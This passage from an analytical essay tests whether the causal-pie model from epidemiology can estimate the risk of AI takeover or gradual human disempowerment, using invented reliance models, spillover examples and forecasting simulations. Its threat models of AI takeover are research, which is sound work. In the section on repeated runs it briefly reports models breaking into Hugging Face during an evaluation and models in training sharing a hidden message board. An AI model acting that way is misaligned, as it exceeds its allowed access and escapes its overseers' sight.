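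Feedback also occurs in Kasirzadeh's description of a takeover, where the AI acquires computing power, which makes it more capable and so helps it acquire more. But this loop involves only one factor, the AI's power, and it could run so quickly that laws, human skills and public opinion barely change. A single slice, "the AI becomes too powerful to stop", can therefore stand for the whole loop. In a gradual catastrophe, the loop runs through jobs, laws and beliefs, which a modeller would want to treat as separate slices.

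The takeover pie still doesn't fully explain extinction. By the standard of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, it also needs slices for the failure of survival and adaptation after the attack. These are easy to add because each describes a barrier that either holds or fails.

Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, suspects that the way many people in AI safety think about causal mechanisms leads them to leave some out. She draws on Kasirzadeh to argue that a model of AI risk defended by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne must become more complicated to include the omitted mechanisms. The same applies to anyone who tries to extend a takeover pie to slower catastrophes by adding slices.

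### An example with reliance and capacity

A small model makes the difficulty concrete. All its numbers are invented. Reliance on AI is measured from 0 to 1. It starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 a year until it reaches 1. Human capacity, meaning people's ability to run their society without AI, starts at 1 and changes every year according to the rule

capacity this year = capacity last year + 0.05 − 0.2 × reliance this year,

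except that it never rises above 1. The 0.05 is what training and practice restore, and the last term is what people forget because AI does the work. People lose control when capacity falls below 0.3.

The table compares unlimited growth in reliance with two policies, one that holds reliance at 0.2 from year 2 and one that holds it at 0.4 from year 4.

| Year | Capacity if reliance keeps rising | Capacity if reliance stays at 0.2 | Capacity if reliance stays at 0.4 |
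|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 11 | 0.21 (control lost) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 26 | – | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 27 | – | 1.00 | 0.27 (control lost) |

Without a limit on reliance, people lose control in year 11. A limit of 0.2 prevents the loss permanently, while a limit of 0.4 only delays it to year 27. At a reliance of 0.25, people forget exactly as much as they relearn (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). Capacity recovers below that level and shrinks every year above it, however small the excess. If reliance were held at 0.3 from year 3, people would keep control until year 73.

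### Why no single slice for reliance works

Nobody loses control unless reliance exceeds 0.25 at some point, so "reliance exceeds 0.25" is a necessary condition and could appear in every pie. But neither that slice nor any other based on reliance alone separates the worlds where people lose control from those where they don't.

The first candidate is a higher cut-off. Suppose that reliance rises to 0.9 by year 9, when capacity is 0.51, and a government then cuts reliance to 0.2. Capacity grows by 0.01 a year from then on, and people never lose control. They do lose control in the world where reliance stays at 0.4. A cut-off between 0.4 and 0.9 counts reliance as present in the world where people keep control and absent in the world where they lose it. A cut-off below 0.4 counts reliance as present in both worlds, and one above 0.9 counts it as absent in both.

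The current level of reliance doesn't explain the loss of control either. When reliance keeps rising, it is 1 in both year 10 and year 11. Nothing new happens in year 11, but people lose control only then. The two years differ in capacity, which reflects the effects of all the earlier years.

Average reliance also fails to predict the outcome, because the timing of reliance matters. Suppose reliance can jump between 0 and 1, and a society relies fully on AI for 5 years out of 15. If those years come in a row, capacity drops from 1 to 0.25 and people lose control. If two years without AI follow each year of full reliance, capacity never falls below 0.65. Li and colleagues make the same point about chatbots, saying that the accumulated harm is more than a count of small failures.

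A slice that combines level and duration works for only one kind of history. The slice "reliance stays at 0.4 for 23 years after year 4" guarantees the loss here, but it covers only a constant level of 0.4. Other levels, and histories that mix levels, need their own slices.

The last resort is to give each year its own slice. Suppose reliance in any year is either 0.2 or 1, and consider only the first 11 years. Full reliance in 5 of those years is enough if they all fall within a span of 9 years, and there are 266 such combinations. Another 21 combinations are more spread out and need 6 years of full reliance. That makes 287 pies, even though reliance has only two levels, nothing depends on chance and capacity follows one short formula.

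The 287 pies are correct. VanderWeele and Richardson showed that for any list of potential outcomes, some set of pies reproduces it, and this holds here with reliance in each year as a yes-or-no factor. But nobody could tell from the pies that a reliance of 0.2 is safe forever, or what would happen in year 12.

Pies can describe a single year well. If capacity is below 0.45 and reliance is 1 for another year, people lose control because capacity falls by 0.15. "Capacity is below 0.45" is a good slice because it summarises everything about the past that matters for that year's outcome. But it doesn't explain how capacity got so low, which depends on earlier years of the same process.

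### When is it too late?

The pie for the loss of control is complete only at the point of no return. In the example, the timing of that point depends on how quickly people can give up AI once they decide to.

If people can stop relying on AI overnight, year 11 is still early enough, because capacity would rise from 0.36 to 0.41 instead of falling to 0.21. If reliance can fall by only 0.1 a year, as fast as it rose, they have to start by year 9. Capacity then sinks to 0.39 in year 13 before recovering. If they start in year 10, they lose control in year 12. With this slower reduction, the pie is complete by the end of year 9, when people still have about half of their original capacity and might see no emergency.

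Whether a measure counts as preventing a catastrophe also depends on the time horizon. Over 20 years, holding reliance at 0.4 counts as preventing the loss of control, but over 30 years it counts as making no difference, even though it gives people 16 more years to find something better.

The example so far has no feedback, because reliance follows a fixed schedule whatever happens to capacity. In a version with feedback, a government keeps reliance at 0.2, but whenever people lose capacity, companies add an equal amount of reliance. At full capacity nothing changes. If one bad year lowers capacity to 0.96, it returns to 1 within nine years. If the bad year lowers it to 0.94, the extra reliance destroys more capacity than training restores, so capacity keeps falling without another bad year, and people lose control 23 years later.

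In this version, feedback makes the pie model fit better in one respect. The loop creates a real threshold at 0.95, so "a shock pushes capacity below 0.95" is a yes-or-no trigger that no researcher had to choose. It closely resembles the trigger in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis but comes 23 years before the loss. For most of that time people could still prevent the loss by cutting reliance far enough, so the shock guarantees it only if nobody reacts.

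### Would people let it happen?

The most detailed criticism of the gradual accounts concerns whether anyone would react. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says both accounts contain feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process down. He thinks this makes them technologically deterministic, with technology driving events while people look on.

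Jedlička lists social mechanisms that could redirect events. People act on what they believe AI will do, whether or not they are right, so fear of mass unemployment could produce a political movement before the unemployment arrives. Groups who lose their jobs may organise against those whose income depends on AI. Countries with different laws and institutions will adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. In the extreme case, which he calls a social singularity, people's expectation of an AI breakthrough changes society so much that it redirects the development of AI.

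In the pie model, "nobody restores human influence in time" is too important to leave among the background factors. Whether that slice is present depends on how the other slices came about and how visible they were. A sudden wave of lay-offs might provoke a revolt that a slow decline in hiring would not, even if both left the same number of people without work.

The gradual accounts do contain some opposing forces, so the charge that they contain none is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries but argues that a society's capacity for self-correction shrinks as harms accumulate. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that pressure on one system spreads to the others, and that AI-run police and surveillance could shut down protest before it became effective.

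Jedlička's historical evidence also supports a weaker claim than the one he needs. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers of the Swing Riots in the 1830s show that people resist technologies that threaten their living. But he concedes that the direct effects of their resistance were often short-lived. The 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI, is a closer parallel, though it involved one profession in one country. He also accepts that some futures may end in disempowerment despite resistance, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

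The gradual accounts describe mechanisms in more detail than Jedlička's criticism suggests. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that institutions come to treat human judgement as a slow and expensive bottleneck, then remove it to save money. This explains why each institution would automate, but not why the people it shuts out would accept the result. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an earlier post defending the theory, responds to a different reaction, from researchers who accept that AI could make human labour less relevant but avoid the implications for the state and culture.

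The reliance example suggests that the disagreement is about whether people would push back in time. A backlash that starts by year 9 preserves human control, and one that starts in year 10 comes too late. Kulveit and colleagues would add that people's power to push back shrinks along with their capacity. Suppose people can cut reliance each year by only a tenth of the capacity they had the year before. A backlash that starts in year 9 then fails, and people lose control in year 13, but one that starts in year 8 still works.

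With these numbers, the weakening of resistance moves the deadline by only a year. A sudden collapse would matter much more, for instance if the police and the army no longer needed human members. We can't judge how likely that is from the revolts of the nineteenth century, because the British government still needed people to work in the mills and serve as soldiers.

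## What can be estimated from a single history

Nobody can run our world twice to find out whether people would push back in time. The statistical extensions of the causal-pie model all compare groups of units, but a global catastrophe would happen to one world, and extinction would leave nobody to analyse it. A single world also has only one combination of factors at a time. If AI systems run critical infrastructure (A) and people can no longer run it without AI (B), the other three risks in the running example are for combinations of A and B that the world doesn't have.

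Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would do little to show whether two causes, A and B, work together or separately. Suppose that a catastrophe would leave survivors to record it, and that a researcher gives even odds to two theories. In the first, A and B work together and the ten-year risk with both present is 0.40. In the second, they act separately and the noisy-OR model gives a risk of about 0.22. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, her confidence in the first theory should fall from 50% to 43%, which is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.78). If a catastrophe happens, her confidence should rise to 65%. She would need to see twelve separate worlds all survive the decade before her confidence fell below 5%.

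### What a risk of 0.40 can mean

In a cancer study, a risk of 0.40 means that 40 of every 100 patients fall ill. A 0.40 risk of AI catastrophe applies to a single world, so nobody could measure it by counting, even if it is an objective chance, as in the stochastic versions of the pie model. In practice, the number is either a forecaster's degree of belief, meaning the odds at which she would consider a bet fair, or the share of a model's simulated histories that end in catastrophe.

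A forecaster's probability for an outcome can differ from the share of simulated histories in which it happens, even when the forecaster chose the simulation's settings. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how quickly AI could take over AI research. With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, 43% of the simulated histories went from full automation of coding to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland's own probability was 60%, mainly because the simulation left out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

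How often an outcome occurs across a model's runs can also reflect a degree of belief. The forecasters run their simulation many times with different settings, and they write that data support only some of these settings and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". If 40% of the runs ended in catastrophe, that might only reflect the forecasters' uncertainty about which settings are right, and it would not show that chance decides the outcome.

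If a weather forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on 100 different days, we can check her degrees of belief by counting how many were wet. For a permanent global catastrophe, we can only use her record on smaller events to judge how far to trust her forecast.

### Countries and companies as units

Comparing countries instead of worlds would provide about 200 cases that rely on AI to different degrees, but it could violate the tests' assumption of no spillover, because AI control in one country can affect its neighbours.

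*Extending the sufficient component cause model* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) adds spillover to the causal-pie model. Its example is an imaginary trial in which researchers assign some people to ride a bicycle 30 miles a week and record who loses at least five pounds. Someone in the other group might notice how happy the riders look, take up running and lose weight too. The paper therefore gives each person a second factor, whether certain "influential others" are riding.

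The same can be done for countries, with a national blackout as the outcome. Suppose that automation never prevents a blackout, and that 100 countries have these invented background factors:

| Pie for a national blackout | Countries with the background factors for this pie and no other |
|---|---|
| Neither the country's own automation nor its neighbours' | 2 |
| The country's own automation | 6 |
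| Its neighbours' automation | 10 |
| Both | 12 |

Automating raises the average country's risk from 2% to 8% if its neighbours still run their grids by hand, and from 12% to 30% if they have automated. The effect is 6 percentage points in the first case and 18 in the second, although no country's background factors have changed. The 12 countries in the last row change from immune to causal when their neighbours automate. The 10 in the row above change from immune to doomed, and automating their own grids doesn't affect their outcome in either case.

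A study from the early years of automation would correctly find the 6 points for those years. Schwartz and colleagues argue that when there is spillover, researchers can still identify what caused the outcomes they observed, but can't assume that the effect will be the same elsewhere. This is a problem for AI because researchers could collect the data in the early years, but the later years are the ones that matter.

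Spillover can also produce a false interaction. Suppose that a country's own automation causes blackouts in 6% of countries, lost skills cause them in another 6%, and neighbours' automation causes them in another 15%, and that no pie contains more than one of these causes. Countries with both automation and lost skills might mostly lie in regions where everyone has automated, so their risk is 27%. Countries with only one of the two factors have neighbours who run their grids by hand, so their risk is 6%. The excess is 0.27 − 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.15, the same as in the running example, even though no pie contains both factors.

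One of the two remedies that Schwartz and colleagues describe is to represent the spillover. If a study includes husbands and wives who affect each other, for example, researchers can use four exposure conditions instead of two. For A and B, this means comparing countries separately according to whether their neighbours have automated. Among those with automated neighbours, the risks are 27% with both factors and 21% with either alone, and the test correctly fails. But the remedy requires some countries whose neighbours have automated and others whose neighbours have not. If every country uses the same few AI models and trades in the same markets, all countries are neighbours and there is only one group.

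The other remedy is to narrow the question to cases without spillover, such as countries with isolated grids. That would be sound, but the study would leave out failures that spread, which include global catastrophes.

AI companies are even more closely connected than power grids. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could steal their algorithms. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One company's caution therefore depends on what its rivals do, and comparing cautious and incautious companies would not measure the effect of caution in general.

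Schwartz and colleagues also discuss effects that are unstable because the factor itself comes in unrecorded versions. If most rides in the bicycle trial happened to be on hills, a later programme of rides on flat ground might not have the same effect. The factor "AI systems run the infrastructure" has a new version with every generation of models, so a risk measured with the systems of 2026 may not apply to those of 2028.

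### Repeated runs of AI agents

Copies of an AI agent are much closer than countries to the units that the tests require, because an experimenter can start the same agent from the same state a thousand times.

An experiment in a simulated control room could vary whether the AI agent controls the grid directly or only advises (A), and whether the human operators lack or have manual training (B). Suppose each of the four combinations is run 1,000 times, and the simulated grid collapses in 2% of runs with neither direct control nor untrained operators, 10% and 15% of runs with just one of them, and 40% of runs with both. The rate with both exceeds the sum of the two single-factor rates by 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.19, so A and B share a pie for the collapse of that grid. With 50 runs of each combination, which is more realistic if people have to sit at the controls,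 the interval would be −0.04 to 0.34 and the result would be inconclusive.

Such an experiment could even provide evidence about determinism. If some starting points always led to a collapse and the others never did, the starting conditions would evidently determine the outcome. If runs from the same starting point ended differently, chance would play a role, at least at the level of detail the experimenters can control.

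Tests of an AI agent would measure the frequency of only one component of a causal pie. A pie can't be complete more often than its rarest component is present, so a low frequency for one component would limit how often that pie can cause a catastrophe. But tests measure frequency per run, and the limit depends on frequency per decade. An agent that does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs will probably look safe in a test of 200. Over 10,000 independent runs in real use, it has a 63% chance of doing it at least once, and popular systems run far more than 10,000 times.

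The frequencies also hold only under test conditions, and in 2026 those conditions failed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi describes how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A test meant to stand in for the real world had affected it. Nobody detected until afterwards that models in training had had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board. This matters more for the statistics, because runs that can leave each other messages are not independent, and a thousand of them might contain much less information than a thousand independent ones.

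### Incident records

Incidents like the Hugging Face hack have an advantage over experiments because they are evidence from the real world. They can establish that a slice is possible. The hack showed that an AI system under evaluation could break into another company's systems.

Incident records are much less useful for estimating risks, because they contain only the cases where something went wrong. The four risks in the excess-risk test are shares, so estimating them also requires the uneventful cases. The bladder cancer study included people without the disease, but an incident record has no such comparison group. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that companies publicly disclose serious incidents, which would lengthen the list without supplying the uneventful cases. He has also proposed giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. This would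 help more with the estimates, because evaluators could count how many comparable runs had ended without an incident, and under which conditions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports both proposals.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on detection. The shared message board existed for months before anyone found it, and might have gone unnoticed for longer without the hack. A company with poor monitoring will report few incidents. If lost human skills make people worse at noticing faults, B therefore lowers the number of recorded incidents while raising the risk.

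People survived and repaired every incident on record. Each incident must therefore have lacked at least one slice of the causal pie for a permanent catastrophe, and the record gives no direct information on how often that slice would be present.

### Testing a forecaster's numbers

Even without data on groups, we can ask a forecaster to estimate the four risks. Suppose she considers our world over the next ten years and gives the risks from the running example, from 0.02 with neither factor to 0.40 with both. These numbers satisfy the excess-risk condition, just as they would if they were observed frequencies. So she must believe, perhaps without realizing it, that there is at least a 15% chance that our world would collapse with both factors but not with only one of them.

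This is a useful consistency check. A forecaster who gives these numbers but describes automation and the loss of skills as unrelated problems has contradicted herself. If she thinks they are separate causes that each work by chance, she should give about 0.22 for both together. The exercise also helps two people find where they disagree, since they may agree on the risk from each factor alone and differ only on the joint risk.

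But the test adds no evidence about the world. She built the joint pie into her numbers, and if she is wrong about A and B, the test will reproduce that error.

The wording of the question also matters. A person asked how likely a catastrophe is "in a world with A and B" might reason that such a world probably has intense rivalry between great powers and raise her estimate, which introduces confounding through her reasoning. The question should instead ask what would happen if someone put A and B in place and left everything else alone. It should also specify how much AI control and how much skill loss to imagine, so that she doesn't picture more of each in the world with both.

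The wording of a question can change survey answers a lot. According to the AI Futures Project, a 2023 survey of AI academics put the median date for human-level AI at 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also changed depending on whether the survey asked for probabilities by given years or for the years that matched given probabilities. An excess of 0.15 is small compared with effects of that size.

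Combining several forecasters creates a further trap. In this invented example none of the three believes that A and B work together:

| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | R11 − R10 − R01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who fears only A | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Forecaster who fears only B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Forecaster who fears neither | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
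| Median | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | +0.29 |
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 | −0.01 |

The medians pass the test easily, but they describe a view that nobody holds. An inequality that holds for every forecaster also holds for their average, so means are a better choice than medians for running the test on a survey. Testing each person's answers separately is better still.

### Simulated histories

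A simulation can compute the alternative histories that we cannot observe. Arnold, Harrison and colleagues (2018) explain in *DAG-informed regression modelling, agent-based modelling and microsimulation modelling* that runs with the same starting population can serve as counterfactuals for one another. A modeller can change one rule and run the simulation again to ask what would happen if a factor were removed in year 4, which a causal pie cannot represent.

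Two other difficulties also become easier to handle. In an agent-based model, the simulated people or companies respond to one another, so spillover is part of the model instead of a violation of its assumptions. The computer also updates every quantity step by step, so the model can include feedback in which AI control erodes skills and the loss of skills then increases AI control. The causal diagrams that epidemiologists use to guide regressions can't include a path from a variable back to itself.

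This approach relies on theory where a regression would rely on data, so its answer about year 4 is only as accurate as the equations. In the earlier example of reliance and capacity, holding reliance at 0.4 led to a loss of control in year 27. The same policy would be safe forever if people forgot their skills half as fast, but nobody has measured how fast a society forgets its skills.

For example, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was at least six weeks and was meant mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. The next day, Lifland published an estimate from the AI Futures Project's simulation that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities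 by a median of 2 to 3 days, or less than half a day for each week of waiting. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

Other researchers have asked the same kind of question about stronger measures. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, studied a rule requiring a company to wait before using each new model in its own AI research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, considered a 15% cap on the share of computing power used to make models more capable.

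| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before each new model is used in AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
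| 15% cap on computing power from January 2027 | About a year for the rapid self-improvement of AI (Larsen and Dean) |

These answers are about dates, which an excess fraction over ten years would miss, and they concern capabilities, not catastrophes. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks for security and alignment. That time could lower the risk by far more than a postponement of 2 to 3 days would suggest if it produces a safer model, but its effect might be close to zero if it produces nothing. The simulation's figure does not distinguish between these cases.

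Lifland's numbers roughly agree with those of Gould and Bostock, but both come from the same project's simulation, so the agreement is little evidence that its equations are right. In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the simulation that changes how quickly AI improves at choosing measurements that track real value, which is one kind of research judgement. AI that can outperform top experts at nearly everything arrives in June 2027 at the AI Futures Project's rate and in February 2029 at ronbodkin's slower rate. Changing this one assumption moves the date by 20 months, about 200 times the simulated effect of Anthropic's delay.

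That comparison is a little unfair. Lifland's estimate is the difference between two runs, so an error that makes both runs too early by the same amount cancels out. The estimate of 2 to 3 days could be about right even if the dates are badly wrong. It depends mostly on the part of the equations that sets how much research slows down when a company has to work with a slightly older model, so it has fewer sources of error than the dates do.

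Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original forecasting method had "huge weaknesses", because people disagree strongly about how one trend will continue and the predictions vary enormously as a result. Three months later, their simulation missed a large speed-up in AI progress. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even the most aggressive version of their simulation had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

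They responded by keeping only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate. In those, the median arrival date for AI that can replace human researchers is February 2027. When they also required the histories to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the first set.

Comparing simulated histories with measurements makes better use of a single history than the alternatives do. Forecasters can measure a gradual process for years before it ends, and each measurement can rule out some of the simulated histories. If something happens that had a very low probability under a model, that is evidence against the model, even without a second world for comparison. A sudden takeover would give forecasters fewer chances to test their models this way.

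The filter can only remove histories that don't match past measurements, though. Two sets of equations may match every measurement up to 2026 and still predict different outcomes when people lose control, because no measurement yet covers that stage. Forecasters can at least extrapolate a trend for the speed of AI research, but they would have to invent the equation for how lost human skills affect a society's ability to recover.

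### Describing barriers without numbers

Since the numbers are so weak, some researchers do without them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis from October 2026, uses the engineering term "failure mode" but assigns no scores and gives no probability of extinction. It breaks a catastrophe into steps: a hazardous process involving AI, real effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, a civilisation-wide disaster, failed recovery and a permanent outcome. Evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others, so each needs its own. Permanent disempowerment has a separate sequence, in which people hand over authority, lose meaningful influence and then lose any realistic way to get it back.

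Blocking an essential step closes off that path, just as removing a slice keeps a pie from being completed. According to the analysis, other paths and shared weaknesses may remain, much as a second pie can cause the outcome after the first is disabled. Unlike the slices of a pie, the steps have an order, though they may overlap and the permanent harm may come during the disaster instead of after it.

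The paper gives one formula, for the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. It also points out that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the gap is shorthand for a question and can't be used to calculate a risk. That restraint is sensible, because a number for the gap would have looked more precise than the information behind it.

Chin similarly traces each risk from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For risks that arise from feedback between many systems, Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering, instead of traditional risk management.

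In both approaches, a plausible list of steps is easy to write and hard to refute. A government with money for one safeguard also can't use them to decide which barrier to strengthen. But they are better than the statistical tests at turning a catastrophe into questions that people can answer about their own world this year. For example, someone can check whether crews have restarted a power station by hand since the last upgrade, and how long it took, without knowing any of the four risks.

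### What each version still offers

The versions of the causal-pie model have different requirements, so they differ in how much of each remains usable when there is only a single history.

| Version | What it needs | Does an AI catastrophe supply it? | What use remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Real conditions that fix the outcome, and comparable units with each combination of factors | No. There is one world, and chance events probably matter along the way | Listing what a catastrophe would require, and checking a forecaster's numbers for consistency |
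| Stochastic | Risks for each combination of factors, and usually a known direction for each factor's effect | Not for the world. Repeated runs of AI agents supply the risks for single components | Experiments on components, and a benchmark for causes that act separately (0.22 in the example) |
| Graded | The level of each factor, and cases where one is high while the other is low | Levels can be recorded for countries and companies, but AI control and skill loss tend to rise together | Stating how much reliance counts as reliance, and setting levels independently in experiments |
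| Rate-based | Dozens of dated events, with all four groups still under observation | Only for lesser incidents, which spill over and often go unrecorded | Asking how much time a safeguard buys as well as whether it prevents the outcome |
| History-based, including simulation | Dates for each factor, and rules for how the factors change one another | Dates, for one history. Most of the rules have to be assumed | "What if" questions about particular years, and discarding simulated histories that don't match events so far |
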